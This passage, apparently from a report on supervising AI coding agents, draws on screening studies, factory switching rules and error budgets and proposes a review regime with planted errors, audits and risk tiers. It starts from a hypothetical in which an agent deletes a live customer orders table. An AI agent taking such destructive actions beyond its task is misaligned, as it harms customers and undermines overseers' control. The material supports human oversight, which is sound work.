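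Planted images might also improve detection, because they make threats seem less rare. In an experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. Adding 50 trials with planted targets to 150 ordinary trials, with feedback on the planted ones, raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not rise significantly. But in a related experiment, planting only one kind of target did not improve detection of the other kind. A team that plants only commands that delete data may therefore get no better at spotting leaked passwords. Planted targets also appeared in a quarter of all trials, a far higher share than most teams could produce.

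Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result. In a laboratory simulation of breast screening, they compared two ways of using the same number of readings. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. With tumour-like shapes, planting raised both the catch rate and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial but decided against it.

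They tested only seven pairs of initial readers, so they could have missed a modest gain. Making people readier to raise the alarm may also be worthwhile when they approve nearly every prompt, even if their judgement doesn't improve. But planting slowed people down in Chen and Howe's first experiment, which used letters. Participants took an average of 22.8 seconds to declare an image clear with planting and 13.5 without.

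The case for using planted errors to measure performance is stronger, provided the errors are realistic. At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the planted images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged about a third of them unrealistic, often because they thought no terrorist would leave a gun in plain view on top of a purse. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the rest. The researchers conclude that the scores probably overstate detection of real threats but are still useful for comparing screeners. In reviews of agent output, faults copied from real incidents would probably make better tests than invented commands that nobody could mistake for ordinary work.

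### How planted errors go wrong

In autumn 2013, two changes at Bassetti's airport made screeners resent a test they had generally supported. The X-ray supplier introduced a new set of images that included many ordinary items, such as nail files and small bottles of liquid. One screener said that while you wonder whether a packet of sweets is a test, "you forget the knife". The security company also began to punish anyone who detected less than 80% of the test images in a month, with unpaid extra hours or lower wages.

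Screeners responded by pressing the button for nearly every container. This guaranteed a good score, because the software then showed them whether the image was planted, but it held up the queue and made the score meaningless. They also continued to tip one another off. After the screeners complained to the labour inspectorate, the company replaced the punishments with extra training, but the button-pressing habit remained.

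A reviewer of agents' work could do the same by questioning every change. A team should therefore count false alarms as well as catches, and use the results to improve the review, not to set pay. It should also be careful with feedback, because in a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about misses made people far too ready to report a cancer.

Tests can also become too easy without anyone intending it. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through American airport checkpoints. When an outside contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. Officials suspected that screeners had often known a test was under way, and some airports struggled to find testers their screeners would not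 recognise. Tests can also lapse. In 2013 almost 14% of airports reported no results from the projected images, partly because software problems had forced officials to switch them off on new machines. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the planted errors, and someone should check that the programme is still running.

### Proposals for people who supervise agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting errors in agents' output too. A reviewer who misses them would take a break, move to other work or retrain. They also propose rotating people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it, and dividing long supervision periods into shifts. Under what they call role separation, nobody would approve work they stand to benefit from. One attraction of these measures is that they don't rely on reviewers to notice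 their own fatigue.

Mitchell and colleagues warn in a position paper that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people aim for it, as happened at Bassetti's airport. They did not test their proposals. Of the three, planted errors have the most support from studies of agent supervision. Anthropic's swapped prompts and Dissanayake and colleagues' silent faults were in effect planted errors, and both exposed weaknesses that would not have shown up in ordinary records. There seems to be no comparable test of rotation or role separation for people who supervise agents.

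### Switching rules in factories

Once a team can measure faults, it has to decide what result would justify more or less checking. If it decides only after seeing the results, the decision may depend on who is most worried or most impatient. Factories avoid this with switching rules, which set the conditions in advance.

The rules come from acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks a sample from each batch, or "lot", and accepts or rejects the whole lot. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces the current international standard back to the American military one. Under "tightened" inspection, a lot has to meet a stricter test. For example, an inspector who normally accepts up to three faulty items in a sample of 125 might accept no more than two.

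SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* summarises the main steps. Inspection starts at the normal level and tightens when two lots fail within five consecutive lots. It returns to normal after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops. In the Department of Defense version, it can resume only after the producer has corrected the fault, and it does so at the tightened level. After a long run of good lots, inspectors can use smaller samples until a lot fails.

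ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a step in which inspectors skip some lots when a producer has qualified through consistently good quality. According to the standard, the rules are meant to protect the customer when quality falls and reward good quality with less inspection. A review order that can only tighten protects the customer but doesn't reward good quality with less review.

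Another American military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, allows inspection to return to normal only after five lots have passed and the producer has corrected the cause of the faults. The second condition is useful for agents, because an agent that can still delete a live database might go five weeks without doing so.

ISO (1999) lists data, records and administrative procedures among the uses of the factory rules, so applying them to code changes isn't a great stretch. But the standard relied partly on the "economic and psychological pressure" that rejected lots put on a supplier. An agent doesn't lose money when a team rejects its work. Any pressure falls on the people who direct it, and they can respond by giving it clearer instructions or safer tasks.

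### Error budgets at Google

Software companies have a similar device in site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping online services running. A team sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and treats the remaining 0.1% as an "error budget". In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a game service that receives a million requests in four weeks is allowed 1,000 failures. If it exceeds that number, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses over 20% of the budget requires a formal investigation and at least one top-priority repair.

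Thurgood stresses that the halt is meant to let engineers concentrate on reliability when the figures show that it matters more than new features, not to punish them. The policy also allows for causes outside the team's control, such as a company-wide network failure, and disputes go to the chief technology officer.

Unlike most orders that follow an incident, a halt under an error budget ends without anyone having to argue that the danger has passed. But Google Cloud (2018) points out that one major outage could use a month's budget in a day and freeze releases for a month, which may be unacceptable in practice. It suggests at least slowing releases drastically while engineers repair the cause. In another example, Google Cloud starts with an automatic alert, then calls in the developers, and blocks releases only when the budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

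Budgets suit failures that are frequent and individually minor. An agent can delete a customer database with one successful request, which would barely register in a count of failed requests. A team could set a budget for agents' changes that it has to reverse, but it should not set one for irreversible losses.

### A proposed regime for one team

The review system below is a proposal, and no organisation is known to have tested it as a whole. The example is again eight engineers whose agents write 16,000 lines a day, here divided into 200 changes of 80 lines. At 400 lines an hour, each change takes 12 minutes to review. Suppose one of the agents has just deleted a table of customer orders.

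The team first removes the agents' permission to delete live data. For the next two weeks, a person reviews every change. Each engineer can spend up to four hours a day on this, and the team leaves a fifth of that time free so that queues don't build up. That allows 128 reviews a day, so the team limits its agents to 128 changes a day instead of asking people to read faster. Like Amazon's 90-day reset, the review order has an end date, when it expires unless a named manager renews it in writing with a reason.

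Meanwhile, engineers work out why the deletion was possible, search the logs for similar events and test the repair. They also sort future changes into risk tiers. Suppose 10 of the 200 daily changes could do irreversible harm, and another 40 are reversible but unfamiliar or could affect many customers. People review these 50, and automated checks handle the other 150.

After the two weeks, each engineer reviews for no more than two hours a day. A fifth of that time is again left free, which leaves room for 64 reviews. Fifty are of changes in the two riskier tiers, twelve are random audits of routine changes that have already gone live, and two are planted errors that someone outside the team hides among the rest. Software withdraws each planted error as soon as the reviewer decides, so it can never go live. If more than 50 risky changes arrive in a day, the extra ones wait and the agents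 slow down.

The team writes down its conditions for relaxing review before it sees any results. After five weeks it will have planted 50 errors. If auditors and reviewers have caught 30 of them, their catch rate is about 60%, though it could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. At 60%, the team needs 498 clean audits to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of routine changes are faulty. With 60 audits a week, that takes nine weeks. A cautious team would assume a 46% catch rate and wait 11 weeks. If the cause of the incident is also fixed, the team can halve the number of middle-tier changes that people review. People still approve the 10 potentially irreversible changes, however good the audit record is.

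Other conditions restore review. If auditors find a serious fault in two of any five weeks, people go back to reviewing the whole middle tier, and some kinds of routine change move into that tier. If serious faults turn up in five more weekly audits before the team has five clean ones in a row, the agents stop making those kinds of change until engineers have corrected the cause. An irreversible loss brings back the two-week rule for the affected system. If reviewers catch fewer than, say, 40% of planted errors, the team gives them better information or fewer items.

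The parts of this regime have very different support.

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Two-week blanket rule | A reasoned precaution while the cause is unknown; the length is a guess |
| Correcting the cause first | Long-standing factory practice, plus the general case for technical limits |
| Risk tiers | Meta's results, though small teams can't copy its risk scores |
| Daily limit | Studies of inspection pace and the mathematics of queues; the exact limit is a judgement |
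| Random audits | Sound mathematics, if the sample is random and the catch rate is roughly right |
| Planted errors | Good for measurement; mixed laboratory evidence that they improve detection |
| Switching rules | Decades of use in factories; untested for agents |

With only two planted errors in 64 reviews, the team shouldn't expect the improvement that students showed when a quarter of trials contained one.

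### Model updates and lucky streaks

Past results predict future ones only if the agent stays much the same. ISO intends its rules for products from one producer using one production process, and requires separate treatment for a different process. Changing the model arguably creates a different process, even if the product keeps its name, and so does giving the agent new permissions or moving it from help pages to billing. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, a count that takes nine weeks may never finish.

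A team can reduce this problem by keeping the old model for its riskiest work while it runs the new one on past tasks in a sandbox. It might also give the old record partial weight, for example by counting 500 clean audits of the previous model as 50. That discount is a matter of judgement, and a new model could fail in a way that none of the old tasks would reveal. Permission limits and separate backups are safer in this respect because they don't depend on the agent's record.

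Even with the same model, a run of clean audits may be luck. Suppose the team copied the factory rule and relaxed review after five clean weeks of 60 audits each. If 1% of routine changes were faulty and auditors caught 60% of the faults in the changes they checked, five clean weeks would happen 16% of the time. With a 30% catch rate, they would happen 41% of the time. The nine-week rule reduces this risk but can delay relaxing review for a good agent. If only 0.2% of changes were faulty, auditors would have a 48% chance of finding at least one fault in nine weeks, which would restart the count.

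These calculations also assume that faults are independent, but one misunderstanding might produce 20 bad changes in an afternoon and then none for months. A period without faults may also mean only that the agents had nothing difficult to do. The Department of Defense allowed reduced inspection only when production was steady, and a team could similarly exclude weeks when its agents did unusually little or easy work.

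The regime also takes effort to run. Audits and planted errors use almost three of the team's 12.8 reviewing hours a day, and someone has to invent ten convincing faults a week. A person working alone, like Grigorev, can't easily plant errors without recognising them during review. A very small firm may manage only 20 audits a month. Even if its auditor never missed a fault, 20 clean audits could not rule out a fault rate of 13%. Such a firm would usually do better to spend the time on backups and tighter permissions.
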